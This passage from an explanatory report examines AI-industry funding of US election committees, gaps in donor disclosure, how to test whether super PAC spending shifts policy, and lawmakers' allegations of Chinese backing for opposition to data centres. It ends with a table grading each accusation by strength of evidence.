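Leading the Future, a group of pro-industry committees, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws and supports candidates from both parties who agree.

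Public First supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to the group's advocacy arm, Public First Action.

The donations are enough to connect these donors with these causes, without forum accounts. The donors gave money to organisations whose stated purpose is to elect particular kinds of politicians, and the organisations then tried to elect them. This is coordination in the sense of a shared plan, and it is legal.

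Disclosure is incomplete, though. One of Guidelight's leaders gave to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a committee that gets most of its money from a nonprofit called Public First. Wang describes Anthropic as Public First's main funder. A voter who looks up the committee will therefore see Public First's name but will have to look elsewhere for Anthropic's. If "most" and "main" each mean just over half, Anthropic supplies at least a quarter of the committee's money. If they each mean 80%, it supplies 64%. Nonprofits of this kind generally don't have to name their donors publicly, and people know about Anthropic's gift because the company announced it.

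The two groups also show that an employer is often a poor guide to a person's politics. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI, while OpenAI endorsed a letter asking for tools to slow AI down, and about 350 of its staff signed it. Someone could support both, since the letter asks for an international effort and Leading the Future objects mainly to state laws.

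It is hard to tell from election results whether a super PAC's spending changes policy. Suppose a super PAC backs 40 candidates and 34 of them win. If those candidates were in fairly safe seats and had an average 85% chance of winning anyway, 34 wins is the expected number, and the PAC might not have affected any race. It could also have more influence than its results suggest, if candidates change their positions on AI to keep it from advertising against them.

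A fair test would record candidates' positions before the group enters their races, then compare later votes by members it supported, members it opposed and similar members it ignored. This is easier for super PACs than for foundations, because super PAC filings give dates and amounts for individual races. As with the congressional aides, the test is difficult because Congress has voted on so few AI bills.

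### China and opposition to data centres

In September 2026, House Republicans Jason Smith and John Moolenaar alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt organisations and social media to campaign against American data centres. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that lawmakers urged the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, to investigate. The request doesn't establish that the allegation is true, and some parts of the allegation could prove true while others prove false.

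The first requirement is a shared donor. An IRS investigation could help here, because American charities generally have to tell the agency who their large donors are but can leave the names out of the public version of their tax returns. If the records showed payments from people close to the Chinese government, that would meet the requirement. The payments would not be illegal in themselves, since foreigners can give to American charities.

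If Beijing had instructed an American group or helped to write its campaign plan, that would be far more serious than a donation to a group that already disliked data centres. An American group that campaigns at a foreign government's request usually has to register as its agent. China has an obvious motive to slow the construction of American computing capacity, but motive is the easiest part of such a case to establish, and American AI companies have an equally obvious motive to blame local opposition on China.

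The phrase "gasoline on the fire" also implies that opposition already existed. People who live near a proposed data centre may object to its noise, its water use or its effect on their electricity bills without any foreign prompting. The lawmakers may therefore mean that China amplifies the opposition, which is more plausible than China having created it, but harder to measure.

Local records could show how much of the opposition started without outside help. Suppose residents object to data centres in 30 counties, and China-linked groups are active in ten of those. If the objections in eight of the ten began before the groups arrived, the groups could have started the opposition in at most two of the 30 counties. They might still have made it louder or better organised in the other eight, and comparing those eight with similar counties where no such group was active would give some idea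 of how much difference they made.

The same questions apply to any company that pays a local group to speak in favour of a data centre. A council hearing from residents on both sides should know which of them have a sponsor.

### How far up the ladder each case gets

The table uses the ladder of evidence that runs from shared background to documented direction.

| Accusation | Best evidence so far | Rung reached |
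|---|---|---|
| Two nonprofits helped organise *Pacing the Frontier* | Public statement of their support | Documented joint work, openly disclosed |
| Effective altruists planned a wider campaign for a slowdown | Forum accounts, past jobs, donations and funders | Shared background and shared donors |
| A donor bought American fears about AI | Published grants and a poll of two countries | Shared donor |
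| Industry was behind the attacks on AI safety | Similar posts after a resignation | Shared background |
| AI companies and investors fund election campaigns | Donors' announcements and election filings | Documented joint spending, partly disclosed |
| China-linked nonprofits drive opposition to data centres | Lawmakers' allegation and request for an investigation | Shared donor, if records confirm the payments |
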